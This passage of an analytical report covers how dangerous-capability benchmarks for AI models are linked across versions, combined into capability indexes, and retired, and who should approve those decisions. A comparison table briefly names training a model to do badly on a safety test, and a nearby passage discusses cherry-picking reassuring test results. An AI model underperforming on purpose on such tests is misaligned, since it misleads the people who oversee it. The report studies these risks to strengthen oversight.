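The two models' average score barely changed, from 0.575 to 0.57, which supports Anthropic's judgement that the versions are equivalent. But the models swapped order, which makes the link almost useless for ranking models this close together. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on the new version, and Anthropic didn't publish an old-version score for it. Opus 5 scored 0.04 higher on the old version than on the new one, and applying that difference to Mythos 5.1 gives an estimate of 0.62. Mythos 5 scored 0.03 lower on the old version, which gives 0.55, and averaging the two differences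 gives 0.585. On the old version, these estimates would rank Mythos 5.1 first, last and second of the three models, respectively.

Using more models would make the estimate of the average change more precise. If the change typically varies by about 0.05 from model to model, as it seems to from these two, the average across two models has a standard error of about 0.035. With ten models, the standard error would be about 0.016, which is good enough for following a trend but not for ranking two models that are 0.03 apart.

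Repeated runs would help show whether the swap was luck. Anthropic already averages over several trials, which reduces the effect of luck but doesn't remove it. If Opus 5 lost 0.04 every time, the new version would suit Mythos 5 better, and no single conversion would be right for both models.

None of this affects the safeguards for models this strong, but it could matter for a small model that scored 0.24 on the new version, because the uncertainty in the link would be larger than the model's lead over the experts, who scored 0.221.

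Sometimes no model has scores on both the old and new versions of a test. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of public evidence on hacking ability, found this problem in OpenAI's capture-the-flag exercises. OpenAI had used its original setup for o3 and earlier models and a rebuilt one for GPT-5 and later models, so those results alone can't show how much of the difference between o3 and GPT-5 comes from the models and how much from the setup. Running o3 once in the new setup would have given at least a rough answer.

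### Linking through shared tasks

Two versions of a test can also share some of their tasks. Linking them this way takes a method from school testing called item response theory, which estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each task together. In its simplest form, the chance that a model solves a task is

P = 1/(1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability and b is the task's difficulty. When the two are equal, the model succeeds half the time. If its ability is one unit above the difficulty, it succeeds 73% of the time, and two units above gives 88%.

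Unlike a percentage score, the estimated ability allows for how hard the tasks were. Suppose model A has an ability of 1 and takes tasks of difficulty −1, and model B has an ability of 2 and takes tasks of difficulty 2. A will score about 88% and B about 50%, although B is better. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026), a simulation study, found that simple averages can go badly wrong in this way when many scores are missing and the tasks vary a lot in difficulty. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) notes that item response theory keeps estimates on a common scale even when models answer different questions.

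That common scale exists only within one analysis. The formula depends on the gap between θ and b, so adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty would change nothing. Analysts have to choose a zero, and they often put it at the average model. If one team analyses the old test with last year's models and another analyses the new test with this year's, the two scales will have different zeros. Tasks that appear in both tests show how far apart the zeros are:

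| Shared task | Difficulty on old scale | Difficulty on new scale | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| B | 1.5 | 0.1 | 1.4 |
| C | 2.0 | 0.4 | 1.6 |

The same tasks look easier on the new scale because zero is set at the average model, and this year's models are better. The tasks' difficulties are 1.5 lower on average, so a model with an ability of 1.2 on the new scale has an ability of 2.7 on the old one.

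This conversion also shows why progress is hard to detect on tasks that are too easy. Suppose last year's best model had an ability of 2.0. On old tasks of difficulty 0, it would succeed 88% of the time and the new model 94%. With 100 such tasks, the gap is only about 1.4 standard errors, which could easily be due to chance. On 100 tasks of difficulty 2.35, halfway between the two models' abilities, they would score 41% and 59%, a gap of about 2.5 standard errors.

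A developer can use the same shift to convert a cutoff score. Suppose it treated models scoring under 30% on the old test as safely below the capability threshold, and the old tasks all had a difficulty of 1.0. A score of 30% corresponds to an ability of 0.15 on the old scale, or −1.35 on the new one. If the new tasks all have a difficulty of 0.5 on the new scale, a model with that ability will score about 14%, so the equivalent cutoff is 14%. If the developer kept the 30% cutoff, it would clear models that would have scored up to 54% on the old test.

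### Where shared tasks fail

Real tasks don't fit the simplest formula very well because some separate strong models from weak ones more sharply than others. Analysts therefore often give each task a slope as well as a difficulty. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did this for eight safety benchmarks, mostly about refusing harmful requests, using answers from up to 192 models. The slopes varied about tenfold within every benchmark.

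When tasks have slopes, two scales can differ by a stretch as well as a shift. In the example, the difficulties of the shared tasks have a standard deviation of 0.50 on the old scale and 0.46 on the new one. Correcting for this stretch means multiplying by 1.09 before adding 1.5, which makes the new model's ability 2.81 instead of 2.7. Three tasks are far too few to show whether the stretch is real.

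A shared task's difficulty can also change without anyone editing the task. If task C had leaked into the training data of this year's models, it would be easier for them, and its new difficulty might come out at −1.1 instead of 0.4. The average shift would then be 2.0, and the new model's ability would appear to be 3.2. The testers could catch this because tasks A and B would still give a shift of about 1.5, but they would need enough shared tasks to see which one was out of line. Moving a task to a new setting can also change its difficulty, as NAEP found when it moved reading questions into different booklets.

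Item response theory is normally used with thousands of test-takers, and there are not thousands of AI models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues checked how stable their estimates were by splitting the models into two halves and analysing each half separately. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, the 25 tasks with the steepest slopes in one half kept only 28% of their estimated slope in the other. Adding assumptions that pull extreme estimates towards typical values raised this to 68%. Their analysis had far more models than a developer is likely to run on a private weapons test, so a link between old and new scores based on a handful of models needs wide error margins.

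The most serious problem for outdated tests is that a task every model solves has no measurable difficulty. A difficulty of −3 fits the results, but −30 fits them better, so the estimate has no lower limit. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues dropped unanswered tasks and those on which all the models did the same, which left 5,067 of 5,255. If a developer waits until a test has fully saturated, the newest models' results on it can't be used to link old and new scores.

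The method also needs results for each task, which developers rarely publish, so outsiders usually have to work with whole benchmarks.

### Combining many benchmarks

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied nearly the same formula to whole benchmarks. Each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, and the expected score is

score = 1/(1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four-fifths of the possible scores were missing. The method still works if enough models have taken several benchmarks each. One group of models can connect an old benchmark to a middle one, and another group can connect the middle one to a new one. Ho and colleagues left out any model with scores on three benchmarks or fewer.

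The Epoch Capabilities Index grew out of this work. According to its *Methodology*, Epoch AI now sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150. Those two models have no error range, because every other model's range shows the uncertainty in its position relative to them.

In April 2026 Anthropic introduced its own version, built on Epoch AI's method:

| | Epoch Capabilities Index | Anthropic's version |
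|---|---|---|
| Scores | Epoch AI's own runs, leaderboards and developers' reports | Epoch AI's data joined to hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks |
| Fixed points | Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130, GPT-5 at 150 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 |
| Error range | 90%, from the statistical model | 95%, from 100 repeat analyses, each with a random 80% of the benchmarks |
| Which models get a score | Those with at least four scores between 10% and 90% | Any model, with a wider error range if it has few scores |

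Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on both indexes, but a score of 160 doesn't mean the same thing on each. Anthropic warns that readers shouldn't compare its internal scores directly with Epoch AI's, because only a few models and benchmarks connect them.

#### How precise the indexes are

In September Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 a score of 161.98, with an error range from 158.20 to 169.00. Opus 5 had 160.73 (157.35–167.11) and Mythos 5 had 159.46 (156.30–165.46). The scores differ by at most 2.52 points and the error ranges are about ten points wide, so the index doesn't show which model is best. The gaps may be less uncertain than the ranges suggest, because dropping a benchmark from the analysis can move all three scores together. Anthropic could show how uncertain the gaps are by publishing an error range for the difference between two models' scores.

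The ranges are wide partly because most of the index's benchmarks are too easy for Anthropic's best models, which makes their scores nearly identical. Epoch AI gives ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, a slope of 0.21. On a benchmark with that slope and a difficulty of 130, a model at 160 points would score 99.8% and one at 165 would score 99.9%. If the difficulty were 160, they would score 50% and 74%.

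A benchmark with a gentler slope stays useful for longer but is less sensitive. WeirdML is as difficult as ARC-AGI but has a slope of 0.08, so a model has to gain about 35 index points to go from 20% to 80% on it, compared with about 13 on ARC-AGI. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a LessWrong post, adds a third factor, which is how much scores scatter around the value the index predicts. It uses Epoch AI's code to plot how precisely different benchmarks locate a model on the index.

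Small faults in a benchmark have a larger effect on capability estimates when scores are near the maximum. In its work on hacking, Epoch AI judged that about 5% of the tasks in CyberGym were described too vaguely to be solved, so it treated 95% as a perfect score. This raises a score of 90% to 94.7%. On a benchmark with WeirdML's slope, that correction would raise the model's implied capability by nearly nine points.

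*Messier* (2026), a collection of test results for AI agents, independently supports the overall ordering in Epoch AI's index. It applied the simplest form of item response theory to different data and ranked 74 models in nearly the same order (rank correlation 0.84). But those models cover a wide range of ability, so the agreement doesn't show that either list puts the top three in the right order.

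#### Why past values move

Like Anthropic, Epoch AI recalculates every model's score whenever it adds results, so values may shift slightly even for models whose data haven't changed. It may also revisit the fixed points. Such shifts are harmless for a chart, since everyone can use the latest version, but they would be a problem for a threshold. If a developer promised stronger safeguards for any model over 165, a model at 164.5 could exceed that threshold because someone added a benchmark.

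The alternative is to keep part of the scale fixed. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which builds a price index for AI services, estimates capability in two stages. It first analyses a set of anchor benchmarks alone, then keeps their values fixed while adding the others, so that recent benchmarks with few results can't distort the link between older and newer models.

Freezing can also lock in early estimates that are wrong. Ho and colleagues think their difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are probably too high, because hardly any models had done well on them yet. If those estimates were frozen, the first models to do well on these benchmarks would look more capable than they are. It seems safer to freeze the difficulties of benchmarks that many models have partly solved, and to keep re-estimating the rest until more results come in.

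#### Choosing the benchmarks

The index also depends on which benchmarks it includes. Ho and colleagues note that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, even though the models' answers would be the same. Anthropic calls the choice of benchmarks its greatest uncertainty and says that another reasonable selection could make Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker.

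This affects attempts to detect an acceleration in AI progress, which matter for Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. In April 2026 the company compared how fast its index was rising before and after a breakpoint. Depending on the breakpoint chosen, progress had sped up by a factor of 1.86 to 4.3. The threshold was about a doubling caused by AI, so the index could not have shown whether it had been met even if the cause had been clear.

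Ho and colleagues had tested this kind of search on simulated data. It detected a real doubling within two or three months under realistic conditions. But when they simulated progress with no acceleration, it gave a false alarm 38% of the time on average. An apparent jump on the index is therefore a reason to investigate, but fairly weak evidence by itself.

#### An index for one dangerous ability

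Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may score low on a general index despite being very capable in its own field. In June 2026 it therefore combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into a separate index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% range: 3 to 13 months) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

Epoch AI found two reasons why some people had argued that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were about equally good at hacking. Several of the benchmarks used in the early comparisons were close to saturated, so both models scored near the top. Some testers had also used an earlier version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. Newer benchmarks such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym left more room for higher scores and showed a gap between the models.

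Combining scores can't make up for the lack of a useful test. The cybersecurity index mostly measures how well a model can write code to exploit a known weakness. Epoch AI knew of no unsaturated benchmark for finding weaknesses in source code, so it looked at how many serious weaknesses companies reported after they got access to Mythos Preview. In May the total for 21 organisations was 262% above the 2025 baseline. But those companies were also spending far more on the search, so an older model with the same budget might have found many of the same weaknesses.

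### Reading how models solved old tasks

*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation*, published in October 2026, describes an attempt to get more information from saturated tests. Two models that both solve a task get the same score, even if one goes straight to the answer and the other tries six wrong approaches first. The difference is visible in the transcript, the full record of a model's reasoning, messages and use of tools.

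The researchers simulated saturation with existing benchmarks and models. They grouped models by the half-year of their release and tried to predict the ability of each group using only models from the half-year before. They looked at 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity. A task counted as saturated if the three best earlier models had all solved it. The prediction methods saw only correct solutions to those tasks, so they could not use differences in scores to tell the models apart.

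To check the predictions, the researchers used item response theory to measure each new model's ability on the harder tasks, keeping each task's difficulty fixed from one half-year to the next.

The best method was to have another language model compare transcripts in pairs and judge which showed more ability, then use the earlier models, whose abilities were known, to turn those judgements into estimates of ability. Its mean squared error was 0.26, compared with 1.37 for giving every new model the average ability of the earlier ones.

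The improvement is smaller than it sounds, because squaring exaggerates the difference. The typical miss fell from about 1.2 units to 0.5, a factor of 2.3. The baseline also assumes that new models are no better than old ones. Extending the recent trend might well do better than that without any transcripts, and the comparison doesn't show how much transcripts would add to such a forecast.

The results were strongest on tasks with many steps. In coding the error fell from 2.14 to 0.14, and in cybersecurity from 1.39 to 0.26. In science and mathematics it also fell, but not by a statistically significant amount. For cybersecurity, removing either the reasoning or the tool use roughly quadrupled the error. This is a problem for outsiders, since developers often hide their models' reasoning. In coding, the method beat the baseline on all six closed models the researchers tried, even without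 the reasoning.

The method predicted poorly for the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. When the researchers applied it to mathematics in early 2025, with late-2024 models as the reference, the error was 0.24 for the three ordinary models and 6.20 for the five reasoning models. The predictions for the reasoning models were 2.1 to 3.0 units too low. Under the simplest formula, a model 2.5 units better than predicted would succeed 92% of the time on tasks where the prediction was 50%. Hiding the reasoning from the judge reduced the error only to 3.37.

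The method underestimated a new kind of model just when ability was rising sharply, and for safety, underestimating is the worst kind of error. It would have falsely reassured a developer who used it to rule out dangerous capabilities. It could still be useful as an alarm, since a finding that a model solves old tasks much more skillfully is worth following up, but a finding that nothing has changed is much weaker evidence.

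### Keeping the old models available

All these methods depend on earlier models. The overlap method needs their scores on both tests, an index needs them to link old benchmarks to new ones, and transcript reading needs reference models with known abilities and saved transcripts.

Models are most useful for linking when neither test is trivial or impossible for them. Suppose the old and new tests have 100 tasks each, and the new tasks are two units harder. A model halfway between would score 73% on the old test and 27% on the new one, and its scores would estimate the distance between the two scales with a standard error of about 0.32. If the new tasks were five units harder, a model halfway between would score 92% and 8%, and the standard error would be about 0.53. The developer would then need nearly three times as many models to get the same precision. A much weaker model might score zero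 on the new test, which would show only that the test is too hard for it.

A developer should therefore run the two tests side by side while the old one can still separate its best models. If it waits until every recent model gets full marks on the old test, it will have to compare the tests using older models, which may fail almost everything on the new one.

The saved model must also be the same one that was tested before. Outside testers often reach a model through an online interface and can't see which model is answering. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues propose comparing its answers to a chosen set of questions with answers collected earlier. Because the same model can answer a question differently each time, they first measured how often this happens. A tester could use this check before treating a rerun as a continuation of an old series of scores.

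### Tests of different abilities

The formulas above assume that one number describes a model's ability on everything the tests cover. When the tests measure different abilities, there is no conversion to find. Suppose these two models take a written virology test and a trial in which they coach novices through laboratory work:

| | Written test | Novices who succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 20% |
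| Model B | 50% | 35% |

Any sensible conversion has to turn a higher score on one test into a higher score on the other, so it would wrongly put A above B in the laboratory. Collecting more data wouldn't help, because the error doesn't come from the estimates.

Real benchmarks show milder versions of this. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than their index predicted, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's models tended to show the opposite pattern. In Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' data, one factor explained 47% of the differences between models across the eight benchmarks, and three factors explained 77%. Models that refused more harmful requests on HarmBench also tended to refuse more harmless ones on another benchmark, so a single safety score would have mixed a strength with a weakness.

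Human baselines are hard to fit on one scale for the same reason. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, another LessWrong post, notes that some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for AI models, so no single order of difficulty is right for both. The post therefore extends Epoch AI's method to four separate skills. Estimating more skills takes more data, though, and there are too few results on dangerous capabilities to estimate several well.

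A developer can still use one test to predict another. If, over 20 models, those with higher written scores had also been better laboratory coaches, the developer could make a good guess at the next model's coaching ability from its written score. But that pattern would hold only for models trained in roughly the same way. Training the next model heavily on virology papers might raise its written score without making it a better coach, and the prediction would be too high. Training it to guide people through practical work might make it a better coach without raising its written score, and the prediction would be too low.

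A developer that replaces a written test with a laboratory trial can't convert its old threshold. It has to set a new one by deciding how much the model may improve novices' results in the trial before stronger safeguards are necessary. The old scores remain useful as a record of what models knew, and a chart should show them as a separate line.

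## Who should decide when a test is retired, and by what rule?

A developer that builds a better test usually decides alone when to stop relying on the old one. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final judgement. There is little published guidance on when to retire a test. Stanford HAI's *What Makes a Good AI Benchmark?* (2024) divides a benchmark's life into five stages and gives quality criteria for the first four, but only suggested practices for the last, retirement.

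### Seven grounds for retiring a test

San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues (2025), in *Deprecating Benchmarks*, go further. To deprecate a benchmark, in their sense, is to stop using it to evaluate current and future models. Deprecation can also be partial, which means repairing the benchmark or dropping only its bad parts. They list seven grounds, and for five of them they suggest which kind usually fits:

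| Ground | What has gone wrong | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation | Scores are at or near the ceiling | Not stated |
| Contamination | Models have memorised leaked questions | Partial |
| Statistical bias | Unbalanced answers reward guessing the common one | Partial |
| Annotation errors | The marking key is often wrong | Partial if the errors are few, otherwise full |
| Task obsolescence | The task no longer matters, or models have solved it | Full |
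| Invalidated assumptions | A simplification behind the test no longer holds | Full |
| Semantic drift | The meaning of the task or its labels has changed | Not stated |

San Joaquin and colleagues set no numerical limits, and compare the list to case law that should grow with experience.

The paper proposes assessing benchmarks regularly. If a benchmark fails, whoever retires it publishes a report with the reasons, a timetable, any replacement and advice on reading the old scores, then notifies users. The benchmark's creators are best placed to do this, but if they have lost interest or refuse, a government agency or industry panel can do it, subject to appeal. The paper also suggests that the EU's AI Office could keep a list of deprecated tests for dangers such as biological weapons, and that developers would have to update their system cards when the list changed.

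One of the paper's sample reports shows how quickly such a plan can go out of date. It gives users of the original SWE-bench six months, from May to November 2025, to move to SWE-bench Verified. The timetable is fictional, but anyone who had followed it would have moved to a test that OpenAI stopped using in February 2026, three months after the deadline.

### Cybench and the DNA screening test

Cybench clearly meets the first ground for retirement. *Section 3*, an online summary of the cybersecurity part of the Mythos Preview card, gives scores of 89% for Claude Opus 4.5, 96% for Sonnet 4.6 and 100% for both Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. The criteria don't settle whether to retire it for all models, because its exercises could still show that a small model is weak at hacking. San Joaquin and colleagues recommend separate lists for different contexts, so an entry could mark Cybench as retired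 for the strongest models only.

Even when a test is due for retirement, it may be worth keeping the exercises and retiring only the score. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* estimated models' ability from how they solved old tasks, including those in Cybench, one of its two hacking benchmarks. The method worked consistently in coding and hacking, but in mathematics and science it failed to beat a simple baseline in four of the ten periods tested.

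SecureBio's DNA screening test is a harder case. Anthropic doubts that the automatic grader can tell which designs would work in a laboratory, and the seven grounds allow two readings of that problem. If it is an annotation error, the remedy may be to repair the grader. If the test has always assumed that a good score means a working design, that assumption has failed and the test should be retired.

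The detailed results make retiring only part of the test look unpromising. In September, Anthropic reported that every model got full marks on two of the five grading criteria, which cover whether the fragments can be made and whether they evade screening. The models differed on the other three, which cover whether the fragments would assemble into something functional, but Anthropic doesn't trust those differences. Keeping only the more reliable criteria would therefore leave a test on which every model already gets full marks. Dropping the whole test would end a series of results that companies selling synthetic DNA have reason to follow, because it shows models getting past some screening criteria. Anthropic announced the planned retirement without naming a replacement.

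### Labels

A label on each score would show whether it can inform decisions or only track trends. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, comes close to requiring one. Developers following it are expected to state whether a score could be strong evidence that a model has or lacks a dangerous ability, and to state explicitly if the test "is not core to the safety assessment".

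A developer could wait until it sees an alarming score and then say the test was only for tracking trends. STREAM partly covers this, because for full marks the developer must give the score ranges that would matter and say whether it set them before or after the test. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared the spring 2025 system cards for OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with this standard. None of the three developers said concretely what results would overturn its conclusions.

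Labels are also harder to apply when a decision rests on an overall judgement. Since its framework changed in February 2026, Anthropic has put less emphasis on calling tests "rule-in" or "rule-out". If a decision draws on thirty scores and many opinions, a developer can say that every score counted a little. It is more useful to ask whether a plausible different score would have changed the safeguards. A different score on the virology test would not have changed them for Mythos 5.1. A different score on the AI research suite probably would have changed them for Sonnet 5, because a score above Mythos 5's would have undermined the argument that cleared it.

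### Triggers fixed in advance

Akhtar and colleagues recommend that creators plan, when designing a benchmark, to start revising, expanding or retiring it once the top models become statistically indistinguishable. A developer could use the same trigger, perhaps only for scores near the ceiling, so that nobody has to decide under pressure whether an inconvenient test still works.

The rule would also need to specify which models to compare and how to calculate the standard error. On Cybench, the best models lead Opus 4.5 by 11 points. That is 2.1 standard errors if all 35 exercises count, but 0.9 with the reduced number of tasks that Akhtar and colleagues use in their formula. A trigger set at two standard errors would therefore fire under one method but not the other. If the rule compared only the top three models, it would fire under both.

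A trigger can also lead to a test being retired when it only needs repair. Reed and colleagues describe OpenAI's use of an early Virology Capabilities Test in which the model picked one correct answer. o1 and its successor o3 both scored 59%. When SecureBio ran the models in its recommended format, which requires finding every correct answer, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%. The questions differed slightly between the versions, but the harder format probably revealed a gap between the models that the easier one had hidden.

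A rule-out test should no longer be used for decisions about strong models once several of them pass its cutoff, but it should stay in use for weaker models. Retiring such a test only when scores approach the maximum is the wrong rule. No Claude model has scored above 0.6 on the virology test, so that rule would never have retired it, even though strong models passed the cutoff long ago.

### Expiry dates and overlap

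Neither San Joaquin and colleagues nor STREAM proposes that tests should expire. STREAM does ask developers to predict how models will perform in the near future, which would help someone choose an expiry date.

An expiry date would stop developers from keeping a test by default, because they would have to write down why it still works before using it for further decisions. But a fixed period doesn't suit every test. Anthropic released about ten models in the year after Opus 4.5, so an annual check would have come far too late for some tests. Other benchmarks last for years, and Akhtar and colleagues found that ARC-AGI was still unsaturated despite long exposure. It would make more sense to review a test after a certain number of new models or any large jump in scores, and by a set date if neither happens.

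When a test expires, a developer needs to run it alongside its replacement for a time, to link the scores and to check that the new test works. San Joaquin and colleagues don't require this, but they note that testers can immediately apply a new benchmark to the models tested on the old one. The sample reports allow users three and six months to switch.

The old and new tests may disagree, and the developer would be tempted to believe the more reassuring one. It could promise beforehand to act on the more alarming result. Suppose each test misses 5% of models that are over a threshold and wrongly flags 20% of those under it. If the errors are independent, acting on either alarm cuts the misses to 0.25% but raises the false alarms to 36%. The errors of real tests tend to overlap, so both effects would be smaller. The promise is useless if the old test is saturated, because that test would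 flag every strong model.

### A log of changes

Official guidance supports a log more directly than it supports any of the other rules. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) was published by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies whose members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. It recommends version numbers that distinguish major redesigns from small additions and bug fixes. Testers who adjust prompts, settings or scoring should record what they changed, why, and how it affected the results. San Joaquin and colleagues want the version number to appear next to the benchmark's name wherever anyone cites it.

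Version numbers alone would have missed some important changes, because Anthropic could redefine "high concern" on the DNA test without changing the program that runs it. A useful log would therefore cover thresholds, cutoffs and removals as well as code. It would explain, for example, why CyberGym was removed from the cybersecurity tests between June and September. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a similar section on changes to the company's safety framework, including new thresholds for automated AI research and novel weapons.

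Some details of a weapons test would be dangerous to publish. STREAM's solution is for the developer to give them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, which then confirms in the system card that it has seen them. The same arrangement would work for a log of retirement decisions. But a log wouldn't prevent a bad decision, so outside approval is worth considering.

### The case for and against outside approval

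A developer free to replace its tests can drop one that has just produced an unwelcome result. xAI may have had good reasons for removing thresholds that its models had already exceeded, but outsiders couldn't tell. The deprecation lists that San Joaquin and colleagues propose don't address this, because they are meant to stop people using bad tests. A public body could use them to retire a test against its creators' wishes, but a developer could still drop a good test without anyone's consent. STREAM doesn't require consent either, since it covers only the quality of reporting.

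Requiring a regulator's consent would create the opposite problem, because outdated tests would stay in use while the regulator decided. Suppose a regulator takes eight months to decide whether a developer can replace an approved set of 40 hacking exercises, and the developer releases five models in that time. If the old test is saturated, the developer adds safeguards that some of the five may not need. If the approved token budget is too small, some dangerous models are released without safeguards, and the regulator's approval gives the misleading test results more credibility.

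A developer shouldn't need permission to add a test, raise a budget or try harder prompts. It should need an outside body's consent only to disregard a result that would otherwise require stronger safeguards. Those safeguards stay on while the body decides. The developer can stop running a test it considers useless, but doing so doesn't clear the model. Under this rule, a developer gains little by dropping an inconvenient test, and a slow regulator can't force it to rely on a bad one.

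The main drawback is the effect on legitimate users. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 was below its novel-weapons threshold but still restricted access to some biology research abilities that could also help weapons makers. Scientists who lost access to a model for months because of a faulty test could fairly complain, so the outside body would need a deadline and an appeals process.

The rule would also have to cover thresholds, because a developer that can't discard a test could get the same result by rewriting the threshold the test serves.

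It isn't obvious who could do this work. METR knows the subject, but its role at Anthropic has been to assess models. METR (2026) based its September review of Mythos 5.1 mainly on background trends and information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview. METR also had ten business days of access to run a few tests. The agreement was unpaid, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it. That is a reasonable way to get an informed opinion, but a body with the power to refuse a test's retirement would need its own access and full control of its text. It would also need a rule for cases where no good test exists, as was the case for METR with Mythos 5 in June.

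### Approving a test or approving a method

An outside body could avoid many of these decisions by approving a developer's method for choosing tests. The developer might commit to naming an ability that the harm requires, choosing an unsaturated test of it, giving the model the attempts and tools an attacker would have, and replacing the test when a stated condition is met. The developer could then change tests without asking each time.

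Recent government guidance tends to support this approach. The international network tells evaluators to state their purpose, define the ability they want to measure, and only then look for tests, checking each for saturation, leaked questions and suitable difficulty. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the American standards agency NIST, introduces a draft that also starts from objectives. In August, NIST (2026) opened a second draft for comment, which describes a four-stage method for organisations to build their own assessments. The aim, according to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2026), is to avoid "one-size-fits-all tests". This is all advice on how to test well, and making it a condition of approval would be a further step.

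| | Approving the test | Approving the method |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing a saturated test | The developer waits for consent | The developer switches and records why |
| Comparing developers | Easy, because they run the same test | Hard, unless they also share some tests |
| Checking compliance | Compare a score with a number | Judge whether the developer followed each step |
| Easiest way to cheat | Train the model to do badly on that test | Choose the eligible test with the lowest score |

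Letting a developer choose which eligible test to report could hide a dangerous capability. Suppose a model over the threshold has a 5% chance of getting a falsely low score on any one test. If the developer runs ten suitable tests and reports only the most reassuring result, the chance of reporting a falsely low score rises to about 40%, assuming the errors are unrelated. An approved method would therefore have to require the developer to name its tests before it sees any results, and to report every test it runs. The international network calls this preregistration and considers it best practice. Under its definition, evaluators document, review and approve the experiments, and draft the report, before they start working with the model.

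Approving a developer's method for choosing tests seems a better default than approving each test, because tests become outdated faster than a regulator can approve new ones. Approving a particular test still makes sense where one score automatically triggers a safeguard, since a developer could otherwise change the outcome by changing the test. Some shared tests would also help outsiders compare developers, even if the results weren't used to make decisions.

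For now, the available methods cover too little. The international network's guidance covers only automated evaluations and leaves out uplift studies, expert assessments and the design of new tests. It only partly covers tests of autonomous agents and refers readers elsewhere for the rest. A regulator that adopted it as the approved method would have a sound procedure for choosing another set of virology questions, but not for deciding whether to replace the questions with a laboratory trial.
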